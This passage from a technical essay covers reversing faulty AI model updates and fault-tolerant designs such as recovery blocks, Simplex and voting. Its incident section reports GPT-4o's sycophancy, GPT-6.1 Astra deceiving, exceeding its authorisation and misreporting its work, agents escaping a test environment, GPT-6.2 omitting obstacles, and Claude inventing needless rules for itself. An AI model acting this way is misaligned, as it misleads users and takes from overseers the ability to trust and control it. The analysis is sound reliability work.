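| Second | 9 units | 1.1 times |
| First | 10 units | None |

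With *R* slices, the speed-up is (*R* + 1)/2 if the bad data are in the last slice. If the bad data are equally likely to be in any slice, the speed-up based on the average work to repeat is 3*R*/(2*R* + 1), which is always below 1.5. Sharding saves more because, with *S* shards, removing one example means retraining only one of *S* models. The best possible speed-up from slicing and sharding together is *S*(*R* + 1)/2.

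The measured gains were smaller because Bourtoule and colleagues removed several examples at once, which fell in different shards. They used 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Data | Examples removed | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Less than 2 points |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Less than 2 points |
| ImageNet | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

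The accuracy loss on ImageNet is the drop in how often the right label was among the model's top five guesses. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced this loss to about 2 points, but SISA cannot remove what that model had already learned.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for privacy, so that a company could delete a person's data on request. They deliberately did not address the removal of harmful data, because their guarantee is stricter than that problem needs. The resulting model must be one the developer could have obtained without ever using the deleted example, whereas a hospital only needs the assistant to stop missing dissections.

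SISA also saves little or no retraining when the data to be removed are scattered across many shards. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, a 2024 paper, lists the burden of retraining several shards at once among SISA's limitations. If 250 harmful documents are spread at random over 20 shards, every shard will almost certainly contain some, and the developer has to retrain all 20 models.

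SISA works much better if the developer can guess which data may turn out to be bad. Bourtoule and colleagues describe a variant that arranges the data by how likely each part is to need removal. A developer that distrusts a new supplier of medical ratings could put all of that supplier's ratings in the last slice of a single shard. With 20 shards of four slices each, removing them would take only 2% of the original training work. The retrained assistant is still a new version, so the hospital has to test it like any other update before patients depend on it.

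## Updates that AI companies had to reverse in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have publicly explained what went wrong with eight updates between April 2025 and April 2026 and how they reversed them. Only one update altered a model's weights, while the other seven altered the prompts, settings or software around a model, so restoring an old checkpoint would not have fixed those seven.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

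OpenAI updates the model behind ChatGPT by testing many small post-training adjustments separately and then combining them in one new model. In April 2025 this process produced a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how that version reached the public.

The GPT‑4o update combined changes in how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and each change had looked like an improvement on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

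The new version did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before release, said it felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive test results than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

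The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this defect because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had just become a reward in training. If users' ratings favoured flattery in training, they would favour it in the test too. The update and the test therefore shared a source of error, much like two versions trained on the same bad data.

OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce flattery, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

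The prompt change gave OpenAI a quick fix while it prepared a slower one. But combining the new weights with a new prompt created a new configuration, which OpenAI could have had only hours to test.

Design diversity and rollback could not remedy all of the harm. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. The restored version was probably somewhat sycophantic too, since OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time before the update.

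Afterwards, OpenAI began testing for sycophancy before releases. It also promised to block a release over bad behaviour even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving stack made its Claude models answer some requests badly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the dates and causes.

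The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were wrongly sent to servers configured for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers made it much worse. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests were likely to go to the same wrong server, so the affected users had worse service than the average suggests. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in this period had at least one message misrouted.

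The second fault was a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on 25 August to servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally made the model assign a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled the change back on 2 September.

The third fault arose from an attempt to repair an older one:

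1. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable next token when the setting for randomness was at zero. Engineers added a workaround.
2. They later traced this to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. A 16-bit number of this type cannot distinguish 0.4001 from 0.4005 (illustrative values), so two steps could disagree about which token was the most probable, and that token could disappear.
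3. In late August 2025 (the post gives both the 25th and the 26th) Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch. Since the workaround no longer seemed necessary, engineers removed it.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a compiler operation that finds the most probable tokens quickly by approximation. For some models and some numbers of simultaneous requests, this operation returned completely wrong results.

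Anthropic rolled back the new code for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September. It also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although engineers could not reproduce the fault there. The rollbacks restored the old protection but did not fix the compiler bug. To remove the risk, Anthropic replaced the approximate operation with a slightly slower exact one and worked with the compiler's developers on a fix.

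Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations on a change, has engineers try it, and releases it to a small canary group first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a programming assistant writes a broken line, sees the error message and corrects it, a test that scores only the finished program records a success.

Users began complaining in early August, but their reports at first looked like the usual complaints, and Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported. For 24 days the routing bug affected about as much traffic as a small canary release would, and nobody at Anthropic identified it.

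### What the mixture of hardware did

Anthropic runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It sells access directly and through two cloud services, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The incident is therefore a rare chance to observe hardware diversity in a large AI service.

Neither of the two TPU faults affected Bedrock or Vertex AI. The routing bug affected both, but it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and hit less than 0.0004% of requests on Vertex AI, compared with 16% in the worst hour overall. A hospital using the same model through Bedrock would have received far fewer bad answers in those weeks than one using it directly from Anthropic.

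It is less clear how much of this protection came from the chips. The compiler bug was in the TPU compiler, so servers with other chips could not have had it. But Anthropic deployed the wrong setting specifically to the TPU servers behind its own service, and it did not specify in its account which chips served customers of Bedrock and Vertex AI. Separate deployment may have protected these customers as much as different hardware did.

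The mixture also slowed the diagnosis, because each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates. The complaints were therefore inconsistent and did not point to a single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic wants users to get answers of the same quality from every platform, but each request normally goes to only one. Because no voter compared answers from different platforms, the diversity limited the damage but did not alert engineers to it. Once engineers knew where to look, comparison helped them isolate the compiler bug in a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. But a single comparison could easily have missed the bug, because the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and switching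 on debugging tools could also change the result.

### Retired instructions in Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it published antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation at length.

At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around Grok restored instructions that xAI had marked as no longer for use. xAI's staff saw the bad replies the next morning and ran experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. When a thread already contained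 hateful posts, these instructions led Grok to write more of them.

The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled Grok. That puts the shutdown at about 3 pm, so the chatbot kept posting for at least three hours after staff noticed the problem. xAI then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt. Engadget does not mention any tests that the update had passed.

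Knight Capital's losses in 2012 also began when a change reactivated code the company had stopped using. Rollback requires keeping old versions, but engineers can archive them outside the running system. Retired code and prompts left in that system can become active again by accident.

Taking Grok offline was simpler than rollback and did not require xAI to know the cause first. xAI could take it offline because people do not urgently need a chatbot's replies on a social network.

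### Claude Code gets worse while the model stays the same

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes in the software around the models, mainly Claude Code. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API were not affected.

The first change, on 4 March, was deliberate. Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. At high effort, the program had appeared to freeze for some users, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. Based on its tests, Anthropic expected slightly worse answers and much shorter waits for most tasks, and it explained the change to users through the program itself. The tests were not obviously wrong, but users valued the lost quality more than Anthropic had expected. Most users kept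 the medium default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April.

Anthropic made the second change on 26 March to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the stored copy of the conversation that made requests cheaper had expired, so the software was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once before resuming. A bug made it clear the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude gradually lost more of the record of why it had made its earlier choices, and became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic thinks the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because requests with missing reasoning no longer matched the stored copy.

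This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions that engineers tried. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. It has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version that customers get.

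The third change was a new line in the system prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so Anthropic instructed it to keep text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regressions, and Anthropic released the prompt with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

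A user who blamed Opus 4.7 and switched back to Opus 4.6 in Claude Code would still have had the harmful line in the prompt, because that line applied to Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Anthropic also tested whether an AI reviewer could have caught the caching bug by rerunning its automated code reviewer on the original change, with access to the other relevant code. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 but not when it used Opus 4.6. A newer model may catch mistakes that an older one misses, and access to all the relevant code probably matters too. But this was a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the company does not report how many false alarms Opus 4.7 raised. It also released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug.

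### A release that tests stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The details come from newspaper reports, including interviews with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorisation" and in how it told users about its work.

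*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less likely to stop before finishing a task, but more likely to carry on without permission and to use outside tools even when that could be unsafe. The improvement and the faults may come from the same change, since a model that is more persistent when it meets obstacles may also be more likely to exceed its limits. A single score for completed tasks would have supported the release because it would have measured only the improvement.

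OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, but in September 2026 it was measuring whether its models stayed within their instructions. It had good reason to, because that summer its agents had broken out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face. The decision is therefore evidence that a company can stop a regression like one that has just caused it trouble, but weaker evidence that tests would stop an unfamiliar kind.

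OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on the next version, on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its description of the model as similar in alignment to GPT-6 Astra but more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. A problem with honest reporting thus seems to have reached users after all.

### Regressions without a reversal

No company seems to have publicly reversed a model update in October or November 2026 in a way comparable to the GPT-4o rollback. Companies did release or keep versions with acknowledged weaknesses.

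On 29 October OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that in OpenAI's own tests the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures. Its score on HealthBench, a set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and its score on the harder questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8. On a mental-health test it fell from 51.7 to 48.7. If the old mental-health score was as uncertain as the new one, a difference that large would occur by chance in about 3% of comparisons.

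OpenAI's tests detected these regressions, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It may have judged that less flattery was worth some additional errors. Whether accuracy got worse also depends on the baseline, because the new version made more factual errors than the model from three weeks earlier but fewer than the model from August.

Anthropic acknowledged a different weakness in late November. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that during long tasks Claude may invent extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. Anthropic had seen this in both Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, so switching between them would not reliably avoid it. The company suggested asking Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones, and gave no date for a fix.

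The same article describes a faster reversal from June 2026. Anthropic had built hidden limits into Fable 5 to stop people from using it to develop other AI models, but withdrew them after two days, when users complained that the model was obstructing legitimate work. The comparison below excludes these limits because they were a policy that Anthropic regretted, not a defect that its tests had missed.

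Users' complaints do not always prove that a model has regressed. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that when OpenAI confirmed it would retire GPT-5.6, some users called its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. They may have found real regressions or may have preferred the old model's manner. Once OpenAI shuts down GPT-5.6, outsiders can no longer check by running both models on the same questions.

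### Days from release to reversal

The table counts days from the start of each release. The first remedy is whatever first reduced the harm for some users, such as OpenAI's prompt change or xAI's decision to disable Grok.

| Update | First remedy | Reversal complete | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | 3 days | 5 days | OpenAI, from usage and users' feedback |
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | 16 hours | Not stated | xAI, from Grok's replies |
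| Claude routing, August 2025 | 30 days | 44 days | Users |
| Claude's stray characters, August 2025 | 8 days | 8 days | Anthropic, while investigating complaints |
| Claude sampling code, August 2025 | 9 or 10 days | 17 or 18 days for Opus 3 | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5, users for Opus 3 |
| Claude Code effort setting, March 2026 | 34 days | 34 days | Users |
| Claude Code caching, March 2026 | 15 days | 15 days | Users |
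| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | 4 days | 4 days | Anthropic, while investigating complaints |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Never released | Never released | OpenAI's tests |

Five of the eight released changes went more than a week without any remedy. Reversing the change seldom took most of that time. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took one of the incident's five days, and Anthropic withdrew the length limit as soon as a test exposed the problem. As the exposure formula suggests, most of the harm built up while companies were still detecting the problem and finding its cause.

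Faults that stop a service from answering are much easier to spot. On 27 November 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5.2 began to fail more often than usual. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records a fix six minutes after the first public notice, though the failures must have started somewhat earlier.

These times come almost entirely from the companies themselves, and outsiders can check few of them. Customers also have to take Anthropic's word that it never lowers the quality of its models because of demand. Companies decide which incidents to explain, and Anthropic said in a 2025 explanation that it does not usually publish so much technical detail.

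These cases cannot show how often updates go wrong, because companies rarely report how many they release. OpenAI reported that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it withdrew one of them. Five updates are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and the other four may have had defects that nobody recognised.

The table omits defects that nobody noticed, and these could have lasted much longer than any it lists. Anthropic's December 2024 workaround hid the compiler bug for about eight months, and engineers discovered the bug only because they removed the workaround.

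## Combining diverse versions with rollback

In most of the incidents of 2025 and 2026, companies took days or weeks to realize they had to withdraw an update. Some designs from fault-tolerant computing shorten this delay by keeping a second version ready and switching to it automatically, sometimes for a single answer. The hospital could use these designs, but each design needs a rule for when to switch, and rules that work for a sorting program or an aircraft often fail on medical advice.

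### Recovery blocks

Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, wanted programs to recover from mistakes left in their design, not just from hardware trouble. His method was the recovery block. Melliar-Smith describes how it works:

1. The system runs the preferred program and saves the old value of anything that program is about to change.
2. An acceptance test checks the result. If the result passes, the system keeps it and moves on.
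3. If the result fails, or the program crashes or takes too long, the system restores the saved values and runs an alternate, a program that does the same job in another and preferably simpler way.
4. If no alternate passes the test, the block reports an error to the program that called it.

The hospital could run the updated assistant first and keep the old version as the alternate. Restoring the saved values would delete a false patient summary before the old version could read it. An ordinary rollback does not delete the summary. This protection lasts only until the test accepts the result. If a bed-allocation program has already acted on the summary, that program must also be rolled back, along with anything that used its output. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) calls this the domino effect, in which a single error can make several interacting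 programs lose all their ability to recover.

The reliability of recovery blocks depends heavily on the acceptance test. In the simplest case of Melliar-Smith's analysis, if a program makes an error with probability *f* and the test misses an error with probability *g*, about *gf* of the results are wrong and undetected. Adding a third program hardly changes this, because an alternate runs only after the test has rejected a result. If a further share *h* of results is wrong because of a mistake common to the programs and the test, the total share of undetected errors is about *gf* + *h*. Melliar-Smith expected *h* to be the larger term in flight control, where years of checking have already removed most of the unrelated faults. He concluded that recovery blocks alone could not make such software reliable enough, but could let engineers change it without making it less reliable.

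Writing a good test is hard even for simple programs. Melliar-Smith's example test for a sorting program checks that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input, but a program that turned 5, 1, 3 into 2, 3, 4 would pass. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) prevents this error with a small, formally verified component that lets the sorting program move items but not alter them. If the list comes back late or out of order, a slow verified program takes over, so the result is correct whatever does the sorting, even a person.

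No such check exists for the answer "probably a muscle strain, can wait". The hospital could reject that answer whenever the notes mention tearing pain or pain that moves from the chest to the back, then use the old version, and call the nurse if it gives the same answer. Suppose this test catches half of the 16 dissections that the faulty update misses. The other eight patients still wait, compared with two if the hospital had never updated. The test would have to catch 14 of the 16 for the combined system to do as well as the old version alone, and a test that good would nearly be a triage assistant itself.

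Using another language model as the test brings back the problem of shared mistakes. Recovery blocks have worked fairly well in ordinary software. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) reports that they covered more than 70% of failures in some complex applications.

### A simple controller in reserve

Sometimes nobody can check whether an output is correct, but a calculation can show whether acting on it would be safe. Lui Sha based the Simplex architecture on this difference. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it combines a high-performance controller that has no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The monitor rejects any command that might make the system unstable. Otherwise, Sha writes, it allows the command without proof that the command is correct.

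Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. This arrangement is compatible with Boeing's decision not to have separate teams write the 777's software, because the fallback is an older design, not a second version of the new one.

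Simplex was meant for updates from the start. In *Evolving dependable real-time systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi present it as a way to add new off-the-shelf components to a running system even though some will inevitably have bugs. A hospital that rents its AI model has the same problem, because the vendor decides when to update it.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller can be much less capable than the one it replaces. This makes it far easier to verify than an old language model. In triage, the safe controller could be a printed checklist of blood pressure, pulse and a few warning signs. The assistant could raise a patient's urgency above the checklist's level but never lower it, so an update that made the assistant ignore dangerously low blood pressure would do no harm. But the checklist would not help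 a patient with normal readings whose aortic dissection feels like a strained back.

The monitor is the weak point. Engineers can calculate where a vehicle might be in the next few seconds, but they have no equation for what happens to a patient whom the assistant sends back to the waiting room. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which applies a similar idea to changes that AI agents propose to cloud infrastructure, describes its assurance as still "probabilistic and calibration-dependent".

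A monitor can also act on uncertainty. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, used Simplex in a laboratory where computer-controlled cars had sometimes collided. Her vision system reported how confident it was of each car's position, so that other software could stop any car the vision system had lost track of. In trials, the vision system reported the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. Confidence would probably be a worse trigger for the hospital, because Sheng and Lu found that a language model's low confidence identified regressions only slightly better than guessing. Stopping a car also causes little disruption, whereas a doctor has time to see only a limited number of patients as a precaution.

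### Running the old and new versions together

*Safe Software Updates via Multi-version Execution* (Hosek and Cadar, 2013) proposed that users run a new release alongside the old one instead of replacing it. Its system, Mx, compares the requests that the two versions make to the operating system. As long as these match, the versions act as one program. If one crashes, Mx returns it to its last saved state, uses the other version's code to get past the crash, and then switches it back to its own code. One bug that Mx survived came from a one-line change to Lighttpd, a web server, in April 2009. The developers took a year to fix it, and until then users had to choose between a version that could crash and an outdated one.

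Mx relies on updates seldom changing a program's external behavior. When Hosek and Cadar ran Lighttpd's tests on 164 successive revisions of the server, 156 made the same sequence of requests to the operating system as the revision before. In contrast, the outputs of two language model releases are almost always worded differently. The hospital could compare urgency levels instead of wording, but its old and new versions disagree on at least 500 of 10,000 cases.

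Unlike a crash, a disagreement also doesn't show which program is at fault. When the two programs behave differently and neither has crashed, Mx discards one of them, by default the old one. At the hospital, that would be the version that still recognises dissections.

A better rule for choosing between the two versions could not do much better on average. Their coverage, as Nagao and Machida use the term, is 94%, and the new version alone reaches 93%, so even a perfect rule would add only one percentage point.

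The gain for dissections is much larger. If the hospital always used the more urgent of the two answers, it would miss two of the 20 dissections instead of 16, but it would raise more false alarms. If it gave every disagreement to a nurse, she would have at least 50 a day to settle. If it always preferred the same version, it would in effect be either completing the update or refusing it.

### Three voters and one faulty change

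Now suppose the hospital has three voters and updates them one at a time, a week apart. To keep the sums simple, all three start as copies of the old version, and each version always gives the same answer to the same notes. The faulty update then goes through the hospital's 10,000 test cases as follows:

| Versions voting | Wrong answers | Dissections missed, of 20 | Cases where the voters disagree |
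|---|---|---|---|
| Three old | 1,000 | 2 | None |
| Two old, one new | 1,000 | 2 | At least 500 |
| One old, two new | 700 | 16 | At least 500 |
| Three new | 700 | 16 | None |

After the first update, the two old versions outvote the defective one. The second update gives the defect a majority, and missed dissections rise from 2 to 16 even though average accuracy improves. The number of disagreements is the same in both weeks, so a count of alarms would not show that the majority had changed. After the third update, all three voters share the defect, so they no longer disagree and the alarms stop.

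The delay therefore protects patients only if somebody examines the disagreements before the second update. The 14 lost dissections average 1.4 a day among 50 or more disagreements. A doctor who read all of them would have a 75% chance of seeing at least one lost dissection on the first day and a 98% chance within three days. If she had time for only one in five, she would need about eleven days for a 95% chance, so a gap of a week would be too short. She could improve her chances by starting with the patients whose urgency the new version lowered.

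During the first week, the old versions also outvote all 400 corrections that the update makes, so the update has no effect on patients. If the three assistants are copies of one model, that week amounts to shadow running with three copies instead of the two it needs, one old and one new. Staggering makes more sense when the hospital already runs three different assistants and the change is something they share, such as a new sentence in the system prompt.

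Security fixes need a faster schedule. If text hidden in a referral letter can mislead the old version, the two unpatched voters will both follow it and outvote the patched one. The fix takes effect only once a second voter is updated, so waiting a week between updates leaves the system exposed for that week.

### Byzantine agreement

deVadoss and Artzt want AI modules to agree on each output by a protocol that works even if a faulty module tells the others different things. To tolerate *f* faulty modules, a system needs at least 3*f* + 1 modules in total, and 2*f* + 1 of them have to agree. With *f* = 1, that means three out of four. Any two groups of three then have at least two members in common. At most one of those is faulty, so a sound module belongs to both groups, and the groups cannot settle on different answers.

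In the protocol they recommend, one module acts as leader and proposes an answer. The others confirm to one another that they have received the same proposal, and commit to it once enough of them have confirmed. If the leader fails to get agreement, another module takes over.

Requiring three of four modules to agree is safer than an ordinary vote of three when errors are independent. If each module is wrong on 1% of inputs, at least three of the four are wrong together on about 4 inputs in a million, while a vote of three fails on 298. On about 590 in a million, two of the four are wrong, so no three agree on the right answer and the nurse has to decide. But if a tenth of each module's failures come from a shared cause, as in the earlier example, the error rates rise to about 1,003 in a million for the four modules and 1,240 for the vote of three, so the additional module and the protocol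 remove only about a fifth of the errors.

The protocol guarantees that the sound modules agree on an answer, but that answer may still be wrong. It also assumes that sound modules given the same input will accept the same output, which is true of ordinary programs but often not of language models. deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing the outputs to a fixed set of actions, which would suit the hospital's urgency levels. Two sound assistants may still assign the same patient different levels, however, and choosing a new leader will not resolve that disagreement.

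Some of the proposal's details are too optimistic. It states that the modules will agree on a correct outcome as long as a majority of them are correct, but by its own formula a system of seven tolerates only two faulty modules, so five must be correct, not four. In an example with five modules, it allows an action after "3 (or 4)" have approved it. Three is too few, because two groups of three out of five may share only one member, which may be the faulty one.

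In another example, five modules in a self-driving car vote on whether to brake for an object. Four identify it as a plastic bag and one identifies it as a person, so the car drives on. The four are right in this case, but if they were wrong, the car would hit a pedestrian. A single vote to brake should probably be enough, just as a single flag can be enough for dissections.

### Restarting a module that loses votes

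deVadoss and Artzt also suggest isolating, restarting or replacing a module that is often in the minority. This adds a form of rollback to the vote, and it helps when something has corrupted a running copy. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens to each of three modules independently about once in 100 days and lasts until the next restart. With weekly restarts on different days, each module is faulty about 3.5% of the time, and two or more are faulty together about 0.3% of the time. Daily restarts reduce the second figure to less than 0.01%.

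Restarting a module doesn't fix a defect in its weights, which requires an older version or a different model. Losing votes also doesn't prove that a module is worse. In the week after the first staggered update, the new version loses at least 500 votes in 10,000 cases, and it is right in 400 of the votes it loses. A rule that automatically replaced a version for losing votes would undo a harmless update as readily as this one.

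A restarted module with a memory also needs the current state, which deVadoss and Artzt would have the other modules supply. If that state includes the false summary about muscular back pain, the restarted module will receive it too.

### What the combinations cost

| Design | Model runs per answer | What the hospital has to maintain |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery block | One, or two after a rejection | The old version, the test and the saved values |
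| Simplex | One | The simple controller and a monitor designed for this use |
| Old and new together | Two | Both versions and a way to compare them |
| Vote of three | Three | Three versions and the voter |
| Byzantine agreement, one faulty module | Four | Four versions and the protocol |

The recovery block needs more computation than it seems to, because its test runs every time. Melliar-Smith thought the suggestion that a test should take a tenth as much computation as the main calculation was probably optimistic, and expected many tests to take about as much as the calculation itself. If the test were a second language model, the hospital would need roughly two model runs per answer. Holding four models with 70 billion parameters each in memory also takes at least eight chips, not counting extra capacity for busy periods.

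Adding versions can make a system slow more often or less often, depending on how many answers it must wait for. Suppose each model answers slowly on 5% of requests, independently of the others. A system that waits for both of two models is slow on almost 10% of requests. A vote of three can act once two answers agree. If the first two to arrive always agree, it is slow on only 0.7% of requests, less often than a single model. A system that needs three answers out of four is slow on 1.4%, and its rounds of messages add further delay. Models that share a busy server will tend to be slow at the same time, which removes much of this advantage.

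For conversations, deVadoss and Artzt describe synchronizing the modules so that all of them wait for agreement before the next turn. A system could instead act immediately and roll back if the modules turn out to disagree. That would be tolerable if the system had only drafted a note, but not if a patient had already gone home because of its output.

Maintenance may be the biggest drawback. The software that runs several versions has to give them all the same input, keep them synchronised, enforce time limits and compare the results, and it can have faults of its own. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) raises this concern about the consensus recovery block, which combines voting with recovery blocks to handle votes that produce no majority. Analysis suggests that it works better than either method alone, but its added complexity may introduce new faults. The hospital also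 has more to test. Three different assistants, each in an old or a new version, can form eight voting groups, and even updating them one at a time in a fixed order produces four of them.
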